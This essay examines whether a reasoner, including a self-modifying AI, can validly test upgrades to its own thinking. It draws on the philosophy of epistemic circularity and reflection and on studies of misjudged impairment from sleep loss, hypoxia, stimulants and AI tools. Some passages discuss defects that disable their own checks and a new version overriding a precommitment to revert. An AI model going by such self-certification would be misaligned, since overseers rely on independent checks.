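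Lynch and Silva (2016) argue in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that one drawback of siding with Alston is that we cannot defend our most basic standards to people who reject them, because a circular argument gives them nothing they could recognise as a reason. Lynch and Silva consider this a practical loss as well as a philosophical one, since people who have to make decisions together sometimes need to justify how they judge evidence.

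Lynch and Silva raise a further problem with the story of Susan and Sally. Susan believes what she sees. Sally takes every experience as a sign that she is in a simulation like the one in the film *The Matrix*, so when she seems to see a lake, she concludes that there is no lake. She still acts as if there were one, and gets on well. Each woman can use her own method to compile a flawless record for it. When Susan realises this, she becomes less sure of her method, and it seems harsh to blame her. Yet if Alston is right, her argument from that record still justifies her belief that her method is reliable, and she knows enough philosophy to realise this. It also seems wrong to withhold a belief while thinking that one has good grounds for it. These claims cannot all be true, and Lynch and Silva argue that keeping Alston's has more drawbacks than he thought.

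If two versions of a reasoner each pass their own test, they are in the same position as Susan and Sally, and as Lewis's immodest methods. Alston may be right that the sound version has justified its belief in itself, but that doesn't help anyone choose between the two. The general puzzle remains open, and *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) is a recent attempt to explain why even a legitimate method should not be able to certify itself.

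### How much to believe a source about itself

Barnett doubts that asking a source about its own reliability poses a special problem. He thinks it is a mistake to believe an unverified source about anything, including its own reliability. He asks how much to believe a source rather than whether to believe it.

Suppose everyone on an island is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. A visitor meets Ann, who is equally likely to be either. There is a 50% chance that she is a knight and therefore right, and a 25% chance that she is a fool who happens to be right, so her answer has a 75% chance of being right. Barnett calls this her *expected reliability*. If Ann says it will rain, and rain was 50% likely beforehand, the visitor should now be 75% confident of rain.

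The figures change when Ann talks about herself. A knight will always say she is a knight, and a fool will say so half the time. Of every four people the visitor might meet, two are knights who make the claim, one is a fool who makes it and one is a fool who does not. Ann's claim therefore raises the chance that she is a knight only to two in three. But if she says she is a fool, she must be one, because no knight would say it. The table compares these claims with what she might say about Ben, another islander who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool.

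| Ann's answer | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| "Ben is a knight" | 75% |
| "Ben is a fool" | 75% |
| "I am a knight" | 67% |
| "I am a fool" | 100% |

Self-praise is weaker evidence than praise of someone else, and self-criticism is stronger evidence than criticism of someone else. This holds even though Ann has no vanity in this example, because fools who are wrong about themselves are always wrong in the flattering direction.

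Self-praise is worth even less if the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, because a knave will claim to be a knight as reliably as a knight will. If all three types are equally common, Ann's claim makes it less likely that she is a fool, but she is now as likely to be a knave as a knight, at 40% each. Her expected reliability stays at 50%. Barnett uses this result against the philosopher Keith DeRose, who had defended Descartes by suggesting that reason's support for its own reliability is worth something, since reason might have indicated the opposite. Descartes feared that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him, and Barnett replies that a faculty like that would also lead him to conclude that it was reliable.

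But Barnett's examples all concern outside sources, such as gauges and strangers, and he suggests that we may not need to verify our own faculties before we trust them. If so, we could legitimately use them to test themselves. Before an upgrade, the candidate rule is an outside source, so the current version should not believe it without evidence. After the upgrade, the same rule is one of the reasoner's own faculties. It would be strange if installing an unverified rule made it trustworthy, so even on Barnett's suggestion, the reasoner should have evidence for the rule before adopting it.

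### Failing and passing

A faculty can expose its own errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Anyone who lays a ruler along the lines will see that they match. She reads the ruler with the same eyes, so she has found by sight alone that one of her two judgments must be wrong. She needs a little more evidence to decide which one. For example, she could cover the arrowheads and watch the difference disappear.

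The forecaster with the faster rule can detect its own error in a similar way. It finished at 85% when it read the six reports about the bridge in alternating order, favourable then unfavourable. Suppose it now reads the three unfavourable ones first, and gives a report full weight whenever the odds are exactly even. Two skimmed reports bring the odds from 2 to 1 down to even, and the third brings them to 1 to 2. The three favourable reports then bring them back to 2 to 1, or 67%. The order of the reports carries no information about the bridge, so the rule must be wrong somewhere. The forecaster can discover this before June using only arithmetic, which the defect doesn't affect.

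It could easily have chosen a less useful test, such as whether the probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, as a sound forecaster's must. The faulty rule gives 85% and 15%, so it passes, but this shows very little because the defect does not affect the sum.

The earlier example of 1,000 candidates, in which 60 of the 100 defects disabled the check, gives a rough measure of the difference. The check rejects 38 of the defective candidates and 45 of the good ones. Failing raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 46%, while passing lowers it only to 6.8%. More generally, if a share b of defects disables the check, passing can multiply the odds that a candidate is good by at most 1/b. With b at 60%, that limit is about 1.7, however accurate the check is otherwise. Failing has no such limit, and it is stronger evidence of a defect the more rarely the check rejects good candidates.

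The asymmetry has exceptions. If every defect kept the check from detecting it, only good candidates would ever fail, so a failure would be evidence that the candidate was good. A faulty current version may also reject a better candidate for disagreeing with it. The test with the reordered reports avoids this second weakness because it compares the rule's answers only with each other.

Passing a check is still evidence if the defects we have reason to fear would probably have shown up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alvin Goldman's point that if eyesight made random errors, we would notice many contradictions. Consistent answers from Ann are likewise good evidence against random error, but not against a systematic error that produces the same answer each time. If she is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and a fool answers at random each time, five claims in a row to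 be a knight raise the probability that she is one to 97%. If she is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, they raise it only to 49%, because a knave would also claim to be a knight every time.

A source is also easier to check when it provides plenty of material. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes a witness we trust only because he says he is reliable from one who gives a long, detailed account. A critical listener can judge the second witness by his own testimony, since a long story gives an unreliable witness many chances to contradict himself. A good record on other matters also helps. Yudkowsky remarks that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, we would have to take its statements about its own origin more seriously. But chemists would have checked that record from outside the Bible, so the check would not be circular.

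### Setting the doubtful reasoning aside

The philosopher David Christensen has defended a stricter rule, that we should assess the reliability of a piece of reasoning without relying on that reasoning. In one of his examples, a person solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins most people's ability to solve such puzzles, although they feel normal. She might recheck her solution, find it valid and decide that the drug has not affected her. Even if she is right, this is a poor reason for confidence, because people impaired by the drug would reassure themselves in the same way. She should instead judge her reliability by how often the drug impairs the people who take it.

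The forecaster's mistake in reviewing its own switch was to weigh its three good results and six bad ones with the rule that was in question. To meet Christensen's demand, it would have had to set that rule aside and simply count the results.

Katia Vavova, another philosopher, considers the argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive rather than to be true, so we should give them all up unless we can defend them independently. But we can't find out whether evolution has led us astray without some idea of what is right and wrong, and if we set aside every belief of any kind, we have nothing left to judge with. Vavova therefore argues that a good independent reason to think we are wrong should lower our confidence, but merely lacking an independent reason to think we are right need not, since nobody has an independent reason to trust all their faculties at once.

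The distinction matters more for a reasoner that can rewrite itself. Demski observes that people who cannot justify their trust in memory still remember things, but a self-modifying agent might lose knowledge it could not justify. If it applied Christensen's demand to everything at once, it would have grounds to delete its memory, senses and logic.

When an upgrade changes one faculty, it is reasonable to demand a check that doesn't rely on that faculty, and the reasoner can provide one. The forecaster's new rule affects how it weighs evidence. Without that weighing, it can still compare forecasts made from reordered reports, or count the good and bad results in its notes. Passing these tests is worth something, because a fault in the rule could not have caused the pass.

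Retraining an entire AI model can replace its weighing of evidence, memory and arithmetic together. The new version then cannot meet Christensen's demand, because it has no unchanged faculty. Vavova's reply means that it need not distrust itself for that reason alone, but it may well have a good reason of the other kind. If one upgrade in ten has turned out to be defective, it should start with a 10% chance that it is defective too, and approval from its own new faculties should hardly change that figure. It also has to use those faculties to read the record of past upgrades that the figure is based on.

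Between these cases, the reasoner has to judge how much a change affects, and it can get this wrong. If the forecaster takes notes only on the reports it reads in full, its records will omit the reports it skims. When it later looks for old questions with conflicting reports to test the new rule on, it will find fewer than there were. Its memory is then one of the things to set aside, although nobody meant to change it.

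## Who judges better, the version before the change or the version after it?

Both the old and new versions of a reasoner can misjudge an upgrade. The old version tends to treat any disagreement with its current opinions as an error, while the new version may have lost the ability to see flaws in its own reasoning.

### Why a new opinion looks like a loss

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it said 90% instead, the penalties would be 0.01 and 0.81, and it would expect 0.25. In general, a forecaster that believes the chance is p and states q expects a penalty of

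p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about the weather, which the forecaster can't reduce by changing its answer. The second is the squared gap between the forecaster's answer and its belief, so the forecaster expects the lowest penalty when it answers honestly.

The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that every coherent reasoner (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) expects its own probabilities to score better than any fixed alternative. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would have a reason to exaggerate.

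Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they also bias the current version against change. If all it knows about a candidate is that the candidate would say 90%, it expects the candidate to score worse than itself, by a margin that grows with the difference between their forecasts. David Lewis described this as immodesty.

### Why more evidence looks like a gain

The result applies only when the alternative is a fixed forecast. Suppose the candidate can read radar images, which the current version cannot. The current version expects that the image will justify a forecast of 90% half the time and 50% the other half. The expected penalty is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.17. So although the current version expected to lose 0.04 by switching to a fixed forecast of 90%, it expects to gain 0.04 by switching to a candidate that forecasts 90% or 50% depending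 on the image.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Good showed that if evidence is free, a coherent agent expects to do at least as well by looking at it before deciding, and better if it might change the decision. Suppose hiring a marquee costs $60, and rain without one would cost $100. At a 70% chance of rain, the agent hires the marquee and loses $60. Now suppose it can check the radar first, which is equally likely to put the chance of rain at 90% or 50%. At 90% it still hires the marquee, but at 50% it goes without, for an expected loss of $50. Its average expected loss falls to $55. If the marquee cost only $40, the agent would hire it whatever the radar showed, so checking wouldn't reduce its expected loss.

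The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let g(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation gives result k. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, while an agent that does not look must pick one act for all of them:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because the agent that looks can always ignore the result and act as it would have anyway. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

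The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out the proof's assumptions. Looking must not spoil the thing observed, as it does in the Abbott and Costello film where Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will respond to the evidence correctly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who should not expect to gain from looking, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

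The table applies this to the rain forecast. All three candidates give 90% half the time and 50% the other half, but for different reasons.

| Forecaster | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Candidate that reads the radar correctly | 0.17 |
| Current version, always 70% | 0.21 |
| Candidate that tosses a coin | 0.25 |
| Candidate that reads the radar the wrong way round | 0.33 |

Good's theorem applies to upgrades that bring in new evidence, such as a radar. Skyrms showed that it also covers changes of mind that come from thinking alone, provided that the agent regards the coming change as a legitimate way to learn. This requires the agent's current probability for a claim, conditional on later giving that claim probability x, to be x. A reasoner can therefore welcome an upgrade without knowing what the candidate will conclude, if it believes that those conclusions will track the truth. But the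 check was supposed to test that belief. A reasoner that mistakes the last candidate in the table for the first will expect a penalty of 0.17 and get 0.33, and it can't use the theorem to detect the mistake.

### When to defer to a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Skyrms's condition as a requirement of rationality in 1984 and called it *reflection*. It implies that a reasoner's present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates it overnight. If every possible set of overnight data would bring his morning forecast below 20%, something is wrong with his method.

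The forecaster with the bridge question can use reflection to test its faster rule before it reads any reports. It starts at 67%, and by its own estimate the first report has a 5/9 chance of being favourable. Under the current rule, a favourable report will bring the forecast to 80% and an unfavourable one will bring it to 50%, which averages 67%. Under the faster rule, an unfavourable report will bring it only to 59%, so the average is 70.5%. The forecaster can therefore predict that the new rule will tend to push it towards "yes", whatever the truth about the bridge.

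The test exposes a conflict between the two versions, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The averages depend on the current version's view of how strong the reports are. Another candidate that had correctly learned that unfavourable reports are weak evidence would fail in the same way.

Reflection is a bad rule for a reasoner that expects its later self to be impaired or to have forgotten something. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not conclude that he can probably fly. Similarly, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget this meal. Because he has spaghetti one night in ten, he will then be only 10% confident that he had it tonight, but this is no reason to doubt what is on his plate.

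Briggs's remedy is to subtract the expected error. Let D be the amount by which the reasoner's later probability for a claim, r, will on average exceed what its later evidence supports. The reasoner should now give the claim probability r − D, on the supposition that it will later give it r. Suppose a magician is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed and otherwise guesses, but is so persuasive that his listener will be certain of whatever he says. The magician will be right 95% of the time, so D is 0.05, and the listener should now give heads a probability of 95% on the supposition that he will become certain of it. A reasoner judging an upgrade has to estimate D by its present standards, so if the upgraded version has better standards, the correction may treat the improvement as an error.

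Van Fraassen defends reflection without the correction. He argues that beliefs produced by hypnosis, for example, are not really the person's own opinions, so the principle doesn't apply to them. For less extreme cases he appeals to integrity. He imagines a scientist who helps discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. The scientist is not a materialist but will have the deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should commit to changing his mind only for good reasons. But he grants that the deficiency might also destroy the scientist's ability to form a considered opinion, in which case he could not keep that commitment. A self-endorsing defect creates the same difficulty, because it affects the judgment the reasoner would need to resist it.

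### Trust without full agreement

Sometimes a reasoner cannot obey reflection even though the candidate is sound. Suppose the candidate is the better forecaster but is only 80% sure of it. If the current version supposes that the candidate is the better forecaster, it must be 100% sure of this on that supposition, so it cannot copy the candidate's 80%. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a weaker condition, *total trust*, to allow for experts who doubt themselves. A reasoner totally trusts a source if, for every quantity X and every threshold t, learning that the source's estimate of X is at least t would bring its own estimate to at least t:

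E(X | source's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

A reasoner can do better by adopting a source's probabilities than by keeping its own, even if they differ from what it would conclude on learning them. Suppose a reasoner is undecided between two possibilities, and knows that the source will give the first 80% if the first is true and the second 90% if the second is true. The source is too cautious, because the reasoner could work out from its answer which possibility is true. But the reasoner would still do better to use the source's probabilities than its own.

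Dorst and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many possibilities, total trust in a source is equivalent to being willing to let its probabilities settle any decision, and also to expecting its estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every strictly proper measure. A better expected Brier score is not enough, as one of their examples shows when applied to rain. The current version gives rain a 40% chance. The candidate is equally likely to give 90% or 40%, and the current version expects rain on 80% of the days when the candidate gives 90% and on none of the others. The current version therefore expects a Brier penalty of 0.165 for the candidate and 0.24 for itself.

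Suppose a ticket costs $85 and pays $100 if it rains. The candidate would buy it whenever it forecast a 90% chance of rain, losing an average of $5 each time, while the current version would never buy it. The current version should accept the candidate if its goal is a better Brier score, but not if it has to let the candidate buy tickets at that price.

Total trust may be too strict a requirement for most upgrades. Dorst and colleagues also define trust limited to particular quantities, since we can trust a weather forecaster about rain without trusting her about whether to throw out old bananas. A reasoner could adopt a candidate for some questions and keep its old rule for the rest. Both kinds of trust depend on what the reasoner expects, so a gullible reasoner can totally trust a bad candidate.

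### What the new version may have learned

Some changes teach people things that nobody could have explained to them beforehand. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses becoming a parent and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. The vampires recommend the change, but they say that no human can understand what it is like, and they now judge it by a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that we cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would value it, though we can still decide whether we want to find out what the change is like.

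Paul is mostly concerned with what people value, but standards of evidence can change in the same way. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects that a doctorate at a certain university would make her believe in God. If the university would ruin her judgment, she should ignore her future belief. If it would alert her to a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should defer to that belief. If it would do some of each, she should correct the belief for the expected error. Briggs's rule covers all three cases, but she can't use it to find out which one she is in. Asking the graduates might not help, because they might well praise their education in all three.

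Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, considers a scholar who has already been through such a change. He tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to accept a philosophical doctrine he would have rejected at Harvard. If students at both universities have the same standards but break them by trusting the local experts too much, the scholar should become less confident. If the universities teach different standards and he applies Oxford's correctly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives him no new reason for doubt. At least one university's standards must be wrong, but it was always possible for coherent beliefs to be unjustified, so the scholar may reasonably say he was lucky to go to Oxford.

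On this view, a new version with new standards could dismiss the old version's objections. But if the new standards still require it to learn from track records, then the defects in past upgrades give it a reason for doubt. On Elga's argument, it could set this reason aside only if the upgrade had also changed how it treats track records, which would not be reassuring.

Elga sees a limit to the appeal to luck. If a coin toss last night decided whether someone would put your brain in a vat and feed it false experiences, you should not simply assume that you were lucky. He says this case is different because we can step back from our senses and correct for possible errors, but at some point we have to rely on our considered judgment. A program that keeps a copy of its old version can step back further than Elga's scholar, because it can put the same question to both versions.

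### The pilot who feels fine

Elga uses hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning at high altitude, to illustrate the danger of breaking one's own standards. A pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk. Hypoxia can make people feel more relaxed and confident than usual, so feeling fine should not reassure her. Elga argues that she should become much less sure of her answer, even if she has made no mistake. In Ye's version of the case, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, impaired pilots reach the right conclusion only half the time. If the pilot is as likely to be impaired as not, and would certainly be right if unimpaired, her answer has a 75% chance of being right.

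In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen calls the pilot Amelia and applies his rule about setting doubtful reasoning aside. Under this rule, she can't show that her thinking is sound by repeating the same arithmetic. A colleague on the ground who has the same instrument readings and no reason to doubt his own thinking could be confident that she has enough fuel. Amelia should be less confident, despite having the same evidence, because the reasoning in doubt is her own. Some philosophers disagree, saying she may stay confident because her calculation is correct. But an impaired pilot would also think her calculation was correct, as the drugged puzzle-solver would.

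Christensen accepts that following his advice can make a reasoner's probabilities incoherent. In another example, Amelia is sure of two facts about her friends' birthdays, and during a flight she correctly deduces a third. The altitude gives her a reason to doubt the deduction but not the first two facts. If she becomes less sure of the third fact and stays sure of the first two, her probabilities are no longer coherent, but Christensen thinks this is still her best option. A new version that took its own possible defects seriously could end up in the same position. It would then lose the guarantee that its own probabilities look best to it, which only coherent reasoners have.

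### Comparing the two verdicts

Amelia can descend, wait until her head clears and repeat the calculation. If the answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. A reasoner that keeps its old version can compare the two versions' answers in a similar way.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are defective. Suppose the old version catches 70% of the defects but also rejects 20% of the good candidates, because it doesn't understand some of the improvements. The new version catches 38% of the defects, because 60% of the defects disable its check, and it rejects 5% of the good candidates. If the two versions make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

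| Old version | New version | Defective | Good | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 19 | 684 | 2.6% |
| Approves | Rejects | 11 | 36 | 24% |
| Rejects | Approves | 43 | 171 | 20% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 27 | 9 | 75% |

If both versions approve a candidate upgrade, the risk of a defect is 2.6%, compared with 4% if the reasoner relies only on the old version's approval and 6.8% if it relies only on the new one's. The hardest cases are those the old version rejects and the new one approves. About four in five of these candidates are real improvements, but the risk of a defect is twice what it was before either version judged them. A reasoner that always sided with the old version would lose 19% of all good candidates.

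The second opinion helps only if the two versions miss different defects. If all 30 defects that the old version misses are among the 60 that disable the new version's check, then 30 of the 714 candidates that pass both are defective, or 4.2%, and the new version's approval has added nothing. This could easily happen if the old version designed the candidate and built one of its own faults into it.

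When the two versions disagree, their reasons can be more useful than their verdicts. If the new version has broken a standard that both accept, for instance by making an arithmetic mistake, the old version can point to the mistake and the new one can confirm it. If the new version has discovered something, it may be able to offer a prediction or calculation that the old version can check without understanding how the new one arrived at it. But if the two disagree about what counts as good evidence, comparing their reasons can show only where they differ.

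The reasoner can also divide the work between the two versions. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so while he could still think clearly, he had his crew tie him to the mast. Similarly, before switching to the faster rule, the forecaster could decide to switch back if more than half of the first nine results were bad. In the trial described earlier, six of the nine were bad, so the forecaster would have reversed the change even though the new version still approved of it.

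Such an instruction can also reverse a good upgrade. A change that produces good results two times in three will produce five or more bad ones out of nine about 14% of the time. The new version might then have a sound case for a longer trial, which it could put to the saved copy of the old version instead of deciding by itself that the instruction no longer applied.

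## How well do people judge changes to their own thinking?

People's thinking changes when they sleep too little, take a stimulant or start using a new tool, and they usually have an opinion about the effect. When researchers compare that opinion with test results, the two often don't match, usually because people miss a decline or feel an improvement that the tests don't show.

### Short nights

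*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) reports a laboratory experiment on 48 healthy adults. Three groups were allowed four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and a fourth went without sleep for three nights. Every two hours while awake, participants took a ten-minute reaction-time test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

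The eight-hour group had few lapses throughout, but lapses in the other two groups increased over the whole two weeks. Participants felt sleepier after the first short nights, but their sleepiness ratings barely rose after that and did not reliably distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a scheduling company's summary of the experiment, reports that by the end the six-hour group did about as badly as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two. It also reports that sleepiness ratings in these groups had risen by only about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with more than two points for the people who stayed awake for three nights.

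Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that the participants were largely unaware of their growing impairment. The evidence is indirect because the participants rated their sleepiness rather than their performance, and someone who feels only a little tired may still know that her reactions are slow. Over shorter periods, sleepiness can be a good guide to impairment. In an experiment with seven short nights, sleepiness and the number of lapses both rose, with sleepiness usually rising about a day earlier.

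On some tests, people could not have detected the effect of short sleep even from their own scores. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe a mental arithmetic task from the two-week experiment. The eight-hour group improved steadily with practice, while the four-hour group hardly improved. Its scores did not fall, though, so anyone in that group who compared her latest score with her first would have concluded that short nights did no harm. To see the effect, she would have needed to compare her scores with the eight-hour group's.

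A reasoner that tests itself before and after an upgrade can make the same mistake if it gains experience between the tests. A saved copy of the old version can serve as a comparison, as the eight-hour group did, if it gets the same practice.

### Low oxygen

Pilots have much less time to notice that they are short of oxygen. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, a review, cites an experiment in which more than 20% of participants failed to start emergency procedures while hypoxic, and 17% started them when they were not.

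These error rates are serious in an emergency, but the participants' judgment was still useful, and an outside check with the same accuracy would be worth having. If both percentages refer to the same group, a decision to act raised the odds that the person was hypoxic more than fourfold, and a decision not to act cut them to about a quarter.

It can also be hard to show that someone who feels fine is wrong. In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, participants breathed air with 9% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of 20,300 feet. Their accuracy did not drop measurably on two thinking tasks, included mainly to keep them busy. Anyone who felt mentally unimpaired may have been right, at least about the abilities the tasks measured.

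### Pills that seem to help

Many students take Adderall, a brand of mixed amphetamine salts, because they believe it improves their thinking. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, tested this on 46 healthy young adults who had never used such drugs. Each took 20 milligrams in some sessions and a placebo in others, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Overall, the drug did not improve scores on any of 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity and intelligence. Participants who had scored below the median without any pill did better with the drug on three measures, but these results could be due to chance because the study made so many comparisons.

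The participants also rated the pill's effect on their performance from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant some improvement. The average was 50.3 for the placebo, so people who took it judged its effect correctly. The average for amphetamine was 55.2.

The participants felt only a small benefit, and the experiment could have missed a real one of that size, because Ilieva and colleagues designed it to detect medium-sized effects. But if the participants were sensing a real benefit, those who felt most improved should have improved the most. The correlation between felt and measured improvement, over all the tests the ratings covered, was −0.06. This gives no sign that participants could sense their own improvement, but it does not rule out some insight, since noise in the test scores would weaken any correlation.

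According to a report on British soldiers in the Second World War, quoted by Ilieva and colleagues, a person on amphetamine "usually judges the effects more favorably than the experimenter." In a 1964 experiment, people overestimated their scores on a calculus test with or without amphetamine, but more so with it.

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) gave sleep-deprived people modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and considered it an effective remedy for the effects of sleep loss on mental performance. But it had a similar side effect, making people overestimate how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after the dose. Amphetamine did not have this effect in the same experiment. A follow-up, *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004), found only a trend towards higher self-ratings with modafinil.

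*Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* found that modafinil gave sleep-deprived drivers some benefit but may also have made them overconfident. A driver who has recovered a little but feels fully recovered might make a trip she would otherwise have postponed, which could put her in more danger than if she had never taken the drug. An upgrade to reasoning could do similar harm if it made a mind somewhat better at reasoning but much more willing to rely on its own judgment.

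### Developers and their AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. On average, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

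*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table converts the results of both trials to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate or measurement | Minutes with AI |
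|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast, first trial | 62 |
| Developers' forecast, first trial | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, first trial | 80 |
| Measured, first trial | 119 (102 to 139) |
| Measured, second trial, original developers | 82 (62 to 109) |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | 96 (85 to 109) |

In the first trial, the developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task. Their records were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown, but no developer could see it in their own work, because none of them did the same task both with and without AI. Detecting it required random assignment and many tasks. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

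In the second trial, both groups were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include no effect. By then, the developers' belief in the tools had also begun to interfere with the measurement. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Since the missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, Becker and colleagues think the true speedup is likely larger than the measured one. They believe AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much more.

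Later evidence also suggests a speedup, though none of it comes from another randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that the tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the finished software. When developers used AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent more of it back for revision. A developer may therefore be right that she writes code faster and still overestimate how much faster her team produces software.

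*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate measures the company's progress, so it cannot show whether individual employees judge their own speed correctly.

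Self-reports are much higher than the results of either trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable it made their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may also have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

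Developers who say AI makes them faster are now probably right. But participants in the first trial also thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. If developers would report a speedup either way, their reports are weak evidence that AI speeds them up.

### Answers with AI help

Someone who reasons with an AI assistant has to judge how well the two perform together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points, which was more than the improvement.

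Other experiments show that such overconfidence is not inevitable. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 learners in five groups, one of which had no AI, and found that learners in every group underestimated their score on a final test of six questions. The average error was 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other help, a difference that could be due to chance. The learners also had some idea of which answers were right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same learner, the learner was more confident in the correct one about 75% of the time without AI and 70% with it, again not a reliable difference.

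People may also misjudge how much they rely on an AI assistant. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI more often than people predicted they would, especially on easy tasks, where the researchers found no evidence that it saved time or effort. Someone who underestimates how often she uses AI will find it hard to tell which of her recent successes were her own.

### Is judging the same skill as doing?

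In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggested that recognising a valid argument takes much the same skill as producing one, so the lack of skill that makes people reason badly also keeps them from noticing that they do. In their experiments on humour, logic and grammar, the weakest quarter of students scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

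This pattern, now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, has another possible explanation. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan reviewed 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's self-assessments and their measured ability. Suppose people place themselves at the 60th percentile on average, and each 10 points of real rank adds only 3 points to their estimate. The weakest quarter, whose real average is the 12.5th percentile, will then place themselves at about the 49th, an overestimate of 36 points. The strongest quarter will place themselves at about the 71st and underestimate themselves by 16 points. The same rule applies to everyone, so the weakest have no special difficulty in judging themselves. Nearly all their errors are overestimates because they rank near the bottom.

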